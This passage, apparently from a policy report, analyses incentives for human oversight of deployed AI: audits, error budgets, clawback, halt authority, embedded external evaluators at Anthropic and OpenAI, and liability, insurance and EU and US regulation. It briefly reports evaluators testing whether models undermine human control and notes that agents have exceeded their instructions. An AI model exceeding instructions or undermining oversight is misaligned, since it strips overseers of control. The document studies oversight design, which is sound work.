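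The second measure doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier model of distorted metrics, even a metric that gave accuracy only half its proper weight secured most of the attainable surplus.

A team rewarded for its audit results can game the audit most easily by choosing what goes into it, for example by submitting its simplest cases. It might also mark doubtful answers as correct. Somebody outside the team should draw the sample at random after the answers have gone out, and a second auditor should mark some of the cases again without seeing the first verdict. The team can also lower the repeat-contact rate by making the company harder to reach, so the audit should count it as a failure when a customer gives up.

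### Charging the business unit for errors

A company can go further and bill the unit that runs the system for the estimated cost of the system's errors, whether or not anyone complains. This estimate is the audited error rate times the number of decisions times the cost of one error. The table shows how three possible charges would affect the unit's budget if it dropped review of a million payments.

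| Charge per error | Review costs saved | Extra charges for 20,000 more errors | Effect on the unit's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3m | $0 | $3m better |
| $100 (the company's own share) | $3m | $2m | $1m better |
| $400 (the full loss, *L*) | $3m | $8m | $5m worse |

The unit keeps the review only if it pays the full loss. A $100 charge corrects the measurement fault by adding the finance department's costs to the unit's budget, but the unit still drops the review because the company itself gains from dropping it.

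Yale University tried something similar with carbon emissions. In a 2015–16 trial, it charged some of its buildings $40 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a figure based on the US government's estimate of the damage to society. The economist Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2017 that these buildings cut their energy use more than buildings without a charge. The trial shows that an internal price can change behaviour even when outsiders bear the harm. However, the sums involved were modest, and a university may care more about such harm than a payments company does.

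The charge only moves money between departments, but if it leads the unit to keep the review, the company gives up the $1 million it would have gained by dropping it. Managers therefore have a reason to argue for a lower *L*. If they persuade the board that a wrong payment costs everyone less than $150 in total, dropping the review becomes profitable for the unit again. The people who estimate *L* should therefore not work for the unit that pays the charge, and they should publish their method at least inside the company.

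### Error budgets

Google judged its software developers on how quickly they released new features and its reliability engineers on whether services stayed up, which put the two groups in conflict. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes how they settled the conflict with an error budget. If a service must answer 99.9% of requests correctly, it may fail on 1,000 in every million. Developers can release changes while some of that allowance remains. When it runs out, releases stop until the service is reliable again.

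For an AI system, autonomy is the natural thing to cut. Suppose the payments company handles its million payments in a month, and a new version of the system gets 0.9% of the 800,000 lower-risk payments wrong. Review isn't worth its cost when the error rate is below 1.125%, so the company lets those payments go out unreviewed and sets the error budget at that rate, or 9,000 errors a month. In the second week, a faulty update raises the error rate to 3.6%.

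| Week | Errors with the budget rule | Budget left | Errors without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 7,200 | 0 | 7,200 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 0 | 7,200 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 0 | 7,200 |
| Total | 13,800 | | 23,400 |

At the end of the second week the budget runs out, and the system automatically loses its permission to pay without approval. Reviewers then catch two thirds of the errors. The 400,000 extra reviews cost $1.2 million and prevent 9,600 errors, which would have cost everyone a total of $3.84 million. The company decided before the month began what would trigger this change, so nobody has to argue that the problem is serious enough.

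This only works if the company has enough spare reviewers. Checking another 200,000 payments a week at three minutes each takes 10,000 hours a week, four times what the company already spends checking the riskiest fifth. A company without those reviewers could instead have the rule restore the previous version of the system, or hold back the type of payment that is going wrong.

The error count has to be estimated from random audits, so it is noisy. If auditors check 1,000 of the unreviewed payments each week, each error they find counts as 200, and the budget runs out when they find 45. They would expect to find 36 in a normal month, but in about one normal month in twelve they would reach 45 by chance. A larger sample makes such false alarms rarer.

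Teams can get round an error budget by relabelling errors or loosening the limit. The Google book mentions loosening the limit as an option for a team that finds it too restrictive. A company that considered only its own costs would tolerate an error rate of up to 4.5%, or 36,000 errors a month, so the faulty update in this example would never have triggered the rule. The board, or a team outside the business unit, should set the limit using the full loss.

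### Deferred pay and clawback

If errors take six months to surface and a company pays bonuses every quarter, a manager can collect a bonus before anyone knows what the cuts did. Banks faced the same problem with loans that went bad years later. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in several countries made banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for several years. Banks can cancel this deferred pay (malus) or recover money they have already paid (clawback).

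Studies of bank pay give this approach qualified support. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal (2015) found that US banks whose chief executives held more of their wealth in pensions and deferred pay, relative to shares, had a lower risk of default during the financial crisis. Cautious banks may have chosen such contracts, so this doesn't prove that the contracts made them cautious. In a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England, Qun Harris and colleagues (2018) found that malus could reduce risk-taking, but that the effect weakened or disappeared when participants had to reach a high target to earn any bonus. A company that defers bonuses but keeps an ambitious volume target might therefore do little to reduce risk-taking.

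Deferral can also weaken incentives that work well. In an experiment by Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper (2015), Indian loan officers who earned more for good loans and lost money on bad ones examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. Delaying the payment by three months reduced the effect. In a theoretical model, Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp (2022) found that moderate deferral can improve risk management under some conditions, while very strict deferral backfires. The delay should probably last only as long as errors take to appear.

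Clawback also depends on somebody deciding to use it. Wells Fargo's board cancelled or recovered more than $130 million from two senior executives over the unauthorised accounts, but only after regulators had made the scandal public. An audited error rate would be a better trigger for clawback because it doesn't depend on publicity. Even then, managers may switch to practices that don't trigger it. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) found that companies which adopted clawback for misstated accounts relied less on accounting adjustments to improve their profits and more on changes to real spending, such as cutting research.

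### Paying vendors for verified results

Vendor contracts create the same incentives as bonuses. In the earlier example, the vendor charged $1 for each contact that did not reach staff. It received $800 for 1,000 contacts, although its chatbot solved only 500 problems and misled 150 customers.

The deployer could instead pay $2.20 for each problem that an audit shows the chatbot solved, and deduct $2 for each wrong answer. The vendor would still receive $800 ($1,100 minus $300), but it would no longer gain by hiding the "speak to a person" button. When the chatbot is about to give a wrong answer, handing the customer to staff would save the vendor $2, whereas before it cost $1.

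The size of the penalty determines how confident the chatbot should be before it answers. With a reward of $2.20 for a right answer and a penalty of $2 for a wrong one, the vendor gains on average from answering when the chance of being right is above about 48%. A $20 penalty raises that threshold to about 90%. No vendor would accept a $20 penalty at the old price if its chatbot misled 150 people in every 1,000, so a deployer that wants a cautious chatbot should expect to pay more for each solved problem and to employ more staff to handle the problems the chatbot doesn't solve.

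Auditing a small contract is expensive relative to its fee. Checking 300 contacts at $5 each costs $1,500, almost twice the fee for 1,000 contacts. A contract for 100,000 contacts needs an audit of about the same size, so the audit takes a much smaller share of the fee. The contract should let the deployer draw the audit sample from complete transcripts and require the vendor to announce model changes in advance.

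Vendors can game outcome payments too. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004) studied publicly funded job training centres in the US that earned awards partly for the share of trainees in work when they left the programme. The centres chose when to record trainees as having left to improve their results, and this appears to have made the training less effective. A chatbot vendor could similarly choose when to mark a case as closed, so the deployer should fix the date when it checks the outcome.

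### Independent authority to halt the system

All these measures depend on someone acting when the numbers are bad. If a team's bonus depends on volume, someone outside the team should also be able to stop the system, and the team's manager shouldn't control that person's pay. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) found that US banks with stronger and more independent risk management before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. This is a correlation, but banks face much the same conflict between volume and hidden losses.

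Reporting lines don't guarantee independent judgement. Ghanem cites a verification standard, IEEE 1012, that asks for technical, managerial and financial independence. A safety team can have its own manager and budget but still check the system with a model from the same family, and so miss the same errors. The share of decisions that end up wrong is:

escape rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

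The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss the kinds of case the system gets wrong. The payments system gets 3% of payments wrong and its reviewers miss a third of planted errors, so if the system and the reviewers failed independently, 1% of payments would be wrong and go undetected. In the earlier example the figure was 1.8%, so the covariance is 0.8 percentage points. Giving the reviewers different information might reduce it, but a new manager wouldn't. Ghanem would still have people hold the last-resort power to halt, because a fault could affect every automated check at once.

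Whoever holds that power also needs to see the evidence directly. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares AI systems that summarise and rank information for officials with intermediaries at the Chinese imperial court. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used court eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past a slow bureaucracy. Over time the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, which gave them much of his authority. A safety officer who receives only a weekly summary from the product team is in a position similar to the emperor's. Niu recommends separating the people who improve a metric from those who judge safety.

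Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that, after adjusting for the growth of their AI industries, those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. These countries may have had fewer failures or dealt with more of them out of public view. Counts of public incidents don't show which, and the same doubt applies when a department reports no problems.

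The main drawback of halt authority is the occasional needless stop. A business unit can undermine this authority without removing it, for example by understaffing the safety team or making halts so unpleasant that people stop ordering them. Regular drills help prevent this, as does requiring managers to record their reasons in writing when they overrule a halt.

Reviewers need protected time as well as authority. The riskiest fifth of payments takes 2,500 hours of review a week, or about 84 reviewers at 30 hours each. The company could limit each reviewer to 20 payments an hour and let the system process more only after hiring more reviewers. A backlog would then slow the business unit, which gives its managers a reason to pay for more reviewers instead of raising the quota. Managers may be tempted to count meetings and email as review time, and tests with planted errors would help reveal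 that.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An organisation can also bring in people whose careers don't depend on it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model alone won't reveal those risks. Apollo Research sells services in this field, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

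Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would be the first to get employee-level access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies supply access and computing.

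On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this seems a lot like contract work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of the other two pilots. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

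| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of past runs |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

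Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on evidence the public never sees.

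Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

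METR has already used its position at Anthropic to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An internal team might have reached the same view, but the public would have been less likely to hear about it.

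Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, although three weeks earlier it had described only narrow categories of permitted redactions. Its reason for the redactions was that the evidence could help other developers speed up. When a committee of British MPs asked about them, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), declined to provide the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

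In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has no authority beyond what Anthropic can take away. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. There are also no settled methods yet for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor can do little to check a company's safety claims if no one agrees on what would confirm them.

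Embedded assessors are therefore better at finding problems than at making a company fix them. They can expose a gap between what a company measures and what is happening, but none of the published terms gives them power to stop a training run or a release. Their influence depends on the board, the public or a regulator reacting to what they publish, and an assessor that wants to be invited back may hesitate to provoke that reaction.

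### Gaming the new measures

People may learn to game an audited error rate, as they do other metrics. If a manager earns a $5,000 bonus by hiding errors and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $50,000 to give them a financial reason to stop. Few employers could impose that. If the bonus were $1,000 and half of such cases were caught, a penalty of just over $2,000 would be enough. Smaller bonuses and more frequent random audits therefore work well together, and both are cheaper than increasingly large penalties.

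Audits don't end the problem, because auditors have blind spots and a team that knows what they look for will eventually make other mistakes instead. An organisation should expect to revise its measures every year or so, and to keep some people reading cases without a checklist.

### Firms that bear little of the harm

Many firms have no financial reason to adopt these measures. If the payments company's board charges the unit for the full loss, it chooses to give up profit. The measures therefore mainly correct the measurement fault. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to make the cost-bearing fault worse, because a careful firm may lose business to a reckless one.

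Some boards will accept the cost because they care about customers, and a public agency should count harm to citizens as its own loss. Customers might also pay for the checks. Each review at the payments company saves other people $6 on average but costs the company $1 more than the company saves, so customers who knew this could offer a fee that left both sides better off. They would need to trust the company's reported error rate, which gives it a commercial reason to publish audited figures. But this can only work for people who are choosing a supplier, not for a patient whose insurer has refused treatment or someone flagged for fraud by a government system.

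## Using liability, insurance and regulation to make deployers bear the cost

When a deployer gains by dropping a worthwhile check, and the people it harms can't go elsewhere, someone outside has to change its incentives. A court can make the deployer pay for its errors, an insurer can charge it more for an unchecked system, and a regulator can fine it. None of them can easily see how carefully the deployer checks its system, and much of this section concerns that difficulty.

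### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a wrong payment costs the payments company nothing unless a victim makes it pay the full $400, which happens with probability *e*.

Under strict liability, *e* is the company's borne share, so it follows the review rule with *e* in place of *s*, and reviews when:

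*c* < *e*(*p* − *r*)*L*

That means 3 < 8*e*, or *e* above 0.375, the same threshold as before.

Under negligence, suppose courts treat review as due care and excuse every company that did it. The company then pays nothing for errors its reviewers miss. Its cost is *c* with review and *epL* without, so it reviews when:

*c* < *epL*

That means 3 < 12*e*, or *e* > 0.25. The incentive is stronger because review also frees the company from paying for the 1% of payments that go wrong anyway.

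This advantage can disappear if courts exclude the errors that reviewers would have missed. The legal scholar Marcel Kahan argued in 1989 that a careless defendant should owe only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. Reviewers would have missed 10,000 of the 30,000 wrong payments in an unreviewed million, so under this rule the company would owe for the other 20,000. If courts follow the rule and can tell which errors reviewers would have caught, the company saves $8*e* by reviewing, and the threshold goes back to 0.375.

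Strict liability also gives courts less to decide than negligence does. Under strict liability, a court has to establish that the system made an error, that the error caused a loss, and how large the loss was. Under negligence, it also has to decide how much review was reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand gave a test for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). It compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size, which is the review rule in another form. But courts seldom have figures for *p* and *r*, and may look at what other firms in the industry do. That is a poor guide if all of them have dropped review, although Hand held in 1932, in a case about tugboats without radios, that a whole industry can be careless.

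A company can also exploit a negligence rule by providing only nominal oversight. If a court accepts a signature as proof of review, the 36-second check gives the company as much legal protection as the three-minute one, and costs 60 cents instead of $3. The shorter check still lets through 24,000 errors in a million payments, and customers bear all the resulting losses.

Under strict liability, a reviewer's signature doesn't reduce the company's liability, but the rule doesn't always lead to careful review. The table shows the company's expected cost per payment.

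| Chance of paying (*e*) | Three-minute review | 36-second review | No review | Cheapest for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $3.80 | $2.52 | $2.40 | No review |
| 0.3 | $4.20 | $3.48 | $3.60 | 36-second review |
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $5.40 | $6.00 | Three-minute review |
| 1 | $7.00 | $10.20 | $12.00 | Three-minute review |

Once a hurried review is an option, the company chooses the careful one only when *e* is above about 0.43.

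The rules also differ in who pays for the errors that remain after a proper review, which cost $4 per payment. Customers pay under negligence, while the company pays under strict liability with *e* at 1. Suppose automation saves the company $5 per payment compared with staff who make almost no mistakes. Under negligence, the company gains $2 after paying for review, so it automates, although customers lose $4. Under strict liability, it would have to cover that $4 itself, so it would not automate. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence can control how carefully a firm does something risky, but strict liability also controls how much of it the firm does.

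Courts could compensate for a low *e* by multiplying damages. If victims make the company pay for one error in four, damages of $1,600 per proven error would make it pay the full $400 per error on average. But obvious errors probably reach court more often than subtle ones, so a single multiplier would punish the obvious ones too much and the subtle ones too little.

### When the deployer can't pay

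A company can't pay out more than it has. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. Suppose a faulty update misdirects all one million of the payments company's monthly payments, causing $400 million of harm. If the company has $50 million in assets, it can pay for at most 12.5% of the harm, even if every victim sues and wins.

Suppose a safeguard costing $1 million a year would cut the yearly chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.2%. It would prevent $3.2 million of expected harm, but under strict liability it would save the company only $0.4 million. Under negligence, if buying the safeguard excuses the company altogether, the company saves 1% of $50 million, or $0.5 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs. Multiplying the damages would not increase either saving, because the company has no more money to lose.

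Owners can make the problem worse on purpose, for example by running the system through a subsidiary with few assets. Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier showed in 2008 that firms can also arrange their borrowing so that lenders are paid before victims. Legislators can respond by requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital, or by making a parent company or vendor liable as well.

### Insurance and the 2026 exclusions

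Insurance makes more money available to compensate victims. It can also make deployers budget for a distant risk this year. If *e* is 1 and the insurer can see whether the payments company reviews its payments, the insurer will charge about $4 per payment with review and $12 without, plus its own margin. The company then spends $3 on review to save $8 in premiums, without waiting for a lawsuit.

If the insurer can't tell whether the company reviews payments, it charges the same premium either way, and the company saves $3 per payment by dropping review. Economists call this moral hazard. A sensible insurer expects it and charges $12. The company then spends $12 per payment instead of the $7 that review and a fair premium would have cost, and the errors that review would have prevented still happen.

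The usual remedy is to make the insured company bear part of each loss. By the same algebra as before, the payments company would have to bear more than 37.5% of the loss from each error for the review to be worth keeping, which is a lot for a firm that bought insurance because it couldn't afford the losses. Alternatively, the insurer can inspect the review. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often regulate safety well through their prices, conditions and advice. But an insurer that asks only whether a person approves each payment will give an undeserved discount for the hurried review. Expected claims are $9.60 per payment under that review and $4 under the careful one, so the insurer has good reason to ask for test results.

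*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) notes that some insurers began excluding generative AI from their general liability policies in January 2026. At about the same time, other insurers began selling policies specifically for AI, with limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

Excluding AI errors from an insurance policy gives a company more reason to check for errors it can afford to pay for, but leaves victims of larger errors with less compensation. Suppose the payments company had a $100 million policy that covered AI errors, and the insurer then excluded them. The company would have to pay a $40 million claim itself. In the $400 million disaster, victims could collect only $50 million, instead of up to $150 million from the company and its insurer together.

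The exclusions are optional, and it isn't clear how many policies have them. They also matter less to this company than to a maker of AI-controlled machinery, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. A firm that sends money to the wrong account would usually claim on professional or cyber insurance instead.

### Certifying that human skill still exists

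Clients have the same difficulty as insurers. When AI can write a report as well as an expert, clients can no longer tell from the report whether the firm still employs people who would catch the AI's mistakes. Bauer uses models to examine whether a firm could prove that it employs such people by promising to pay for failures.

In the payments example, suppose two firms each promise $400 for every wrong payment, and always keep the promise. For each payment handled, the firm with careful reviewers spends $3 on review and an average of $4 on claims, while the firm with hurried reviewers spends 60 cents on review and $9.60 on claims. If customers will pay $8 per payment for a service with this promise, the careful firm gains $1 and the hurried firm loses $2.20. Only the careful firm makes the offer, so customers can take the offer as a sign of careful review.

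The promise is worth only what the customer can collect, which depends on the firm's capital and its insurer's. In *Insuring the Fallback*, one certificate can distinguish skilled firms from unskilled ones only over a certain range of client stakes. The width of that range is at best proportional to:

firm's own capital + (1 + insurer's loading) × audit precision × insurer's capacity

The loading is the insurer's markup over expected claims, and audit precision is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how skilled the firm is. For a firm with $1 million of its own capital, $10 million from the insurer and a 20% loading, the width is $7 million if audits succeed half the time. If the insurer never audits, the width is $1 million, and extra insurance doesn't increase it.

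Insurance without audits can penalise careful firms. If half of an insurer's customers are careful and half are hurried, and it charges them all the average expected claim of $6.80 per payment, the careful firms overpay by $2.80 and the hurried ones underpay by the same amount. Bauer finds that auditing removes this subsidy, but that a very informative audit can also make the promise redundant if clients see the results. This does clients little harm, because they have already learned what they wanted to know from the audit.

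The model assumes that there are two types of firm, that the AI's failures on different jobs are independent, that everyone is risk-neutral, and that clients can't cause or fake a failure. The independence assumption is the most likely to mislead, because a faulty update can cause thousands of failures at once and exhaust the capital behind every promise.

A second paper, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), considers how large a promise courts will enforce. If clients can prove only some failures, a firm has to promise more than the actual loss to compensate them fully, just as a court has to multiply damages when *e* is low. Suppose clients could normally prove 60% of failures, but the checker shares an underlying model with the system it checks, which cuts that share by a fifth, to 48%. The promise must then be at least 1/0.48, or about 2.1, times the loss.

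English courts refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest, a test the UK Supreme Court set in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015). Bauer supposes that keeping skilled people available might count as such an interest. Courts would recognise it only if the penalties firms promised to pay were visibly distinguishing skilled firms from unskilled ones, which can happen only if courts enforce large penalties. Courts can therefore settle into either enforcing large penalties or refusing to.

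In this model, a long and deep withdrawal of insurance can tip courts from the permissive approach to the strict one, and they stay strict for a very long time even after the insurance is restored. For England, Bauer puts the tipping point at promises worth 1.77 times the loss.

That number is illustrative, because Bauer chose the model's settings from legal sources and earlier theoretical work rather than estimating them from market data. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but the central assumption is that courts would recognise this interest, and Bauer knows of none that has. Bauer also discloses running a compliance advisory firm, which could benefit if such certificates became popular. The audit result is the more useful of the two for now, because it needs no change in the law.

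### Product liability in the European Union

Makers of AI systems will soon face stricter liability in Europe. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and holds manufacturers liable for defects even when they are not at fault. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

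A victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or its link to the damage is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but they still raise *e*, as does the directive's ban on limiting liability by contract.

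The directive mainly makes manufacturers liable. Deployers are generally liable under it only if they count as manufacturers, which they do if they build a system for their own use, sell it under their own name or substantially modify it. When a defect and somebody else's negligence together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. If a patient is injured because a hospital stopped checking a faulty diagnostic system, the manufacturer could therefore have to pay all the compensation, unless national law lets it recover part from the hospital. Manufacturers may respond by requiring human checks in their contracts.

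The directive also doesn't cover many of the errors in this field. It applies to death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not to purely financial loss or discrimination, and only individuals can claim under it. A customer who buys a $30 part because of a chatbot's bad advice can't claim, and neither can a business whose payment goes to the wrong account. If a liable company is bankrupt, member states may compensate its victims through a special scheme but don't have to.

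In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring fault-based claims, including against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer writes that no replacement is planned. People with purely financial losses therefore depend on contract law and each country's negligence rules.

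### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties before anyone suffers harm. Its high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who qualifies for public benefits, so a system like MiDAS or Robodebt would probably fall within it if it were used in the EU and met the Act's definition of AI. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, stop them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

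The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. For most high-risk uses, they must also tell people that an AI system is helping to make decisions about them. This last duty could raise the share of victims who notice an error, the first fraction in the calculation of *s*.

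Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason.

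Systems already on the market by those dates, and later copies of the same models, stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private deployer therefore has some reason to buy early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the system safer.

Once these duties apply, they will move the cost of oversight to providers and deployers, but they won't provide compensation for errors. They also won't cover either company in the running examples. Nannini and colleagues classify a customer service agent as high-risk only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions, and an invoice-processing agent only if it assesses creditworthiness.

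Article 26 of the EU AI Act describes who the reviewers should be but sets no standard for how many errors they should catch. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from a professional association, reports that teams asked for proof of oversight tend to point to an organisation chart. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A deployer's quota can leave reviewers no time to heed a warning that the provider has put on the screen.

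Regulators can fine a company even if no victim notices an error, but the fine has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from dropping review, even when inspections are rare. The payments company gains $1 million a month by dropping review when it bears a quarter of the cost of errors. If a similar company had a high-risk system and regulators inspected one firm in ten each year, the fine would have to exceed $120 million to cancel the $12 million annual gain. The AI Act's maximum fine for breaking the deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so only a company with a turnover of at least about €4 billion could face a fine that size. More frequent inspections would make smaller fines more effective.

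### Chatbots and insurance refusals in North America

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made a deployer pay for a chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot wrongly said that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) records that the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

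The ruling makes the deployer cover a customer's loss, but only if the customer notices the error and pursues a claim. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and waited more than a year for the decision. An airline could pay every such claim and still save money by leaving its chatbot unchecked. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its rulings don't bind other courts.

California has barred Air Canada's argument by statute. Since January 2026, under AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create strict liability, so defendants can still dispute that they were careless, that the system caused the harm, or that the harm was foreseeable. Blycha and colleagues think foreseeability is becoming harder to dispute, because published incidents have given people reason to expect that agents will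 exceed their instructions. California's suit against OpenAI may test how much a developer should have foreseen.

Several US states restrict health insurers' use of automated systems to refuse care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and requires any AI tool to take account of the patient's own medical history. Texas has barred insurers from using automated systems to make such refusals. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent judgement.

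These laws make insurers pay for a professional's time, which Cigna's PxDx system had largely saved, but they do little to change who pays for a wrongful refusal. State laws also have limited reach. Federal law governs Medicare Advantage and many employers' health plans, so state laws would not have settled the dispute over nH Predict. Cigna's doctors did sign its refusals, but Arizona's requirement of independent judgement would make a signature after 1.2 seconds harder to defend, if somebody obtained the records showing how long the doctor took.

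### Audits and incident reports for AI developers

Three states, including California and New York, regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

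A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

Developers pay for the audits and reports, but this spending does not compensate victims for their losses. Victims could still benefit indirectly by using the reports in a later lawsuit as evidence that a developer knew about a danger.

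The laws leave out almost everything that an ordinary deployer does. California's, for example, covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It wouldn't apply to the payments company, which didn't build a frontier model and whose $400 million disaster would be too small anyway. A wrongly refused nursing-home stay is even further from the harms these laws were written to prevent.

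### The case against stricter rules

Complying with a rule often costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one. Suppose audits, records and legal advice cost $600,000 a year. That is 5 cents per payment for the payments company, which handles 12 million payments a year, but $5 per payment for a rival that handles 120,000, which is more than a review costs. The rival may close or sell itself to a larger firm, and dissatisfied customers would then have fewer alternatives.

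New York exempts developers with lower revenue, and the Digital Omnibus lowers the maximum fines for some medium-sized firms. But small firms are the most likely to be unable to pay damages, so exempting them removes a safeguard where liability is weakest. It would be better to base exemptions on how much harm a system could do. Compulsory insurance partly does this, since a firm with few payments and a low potential loss should pay a small premium.

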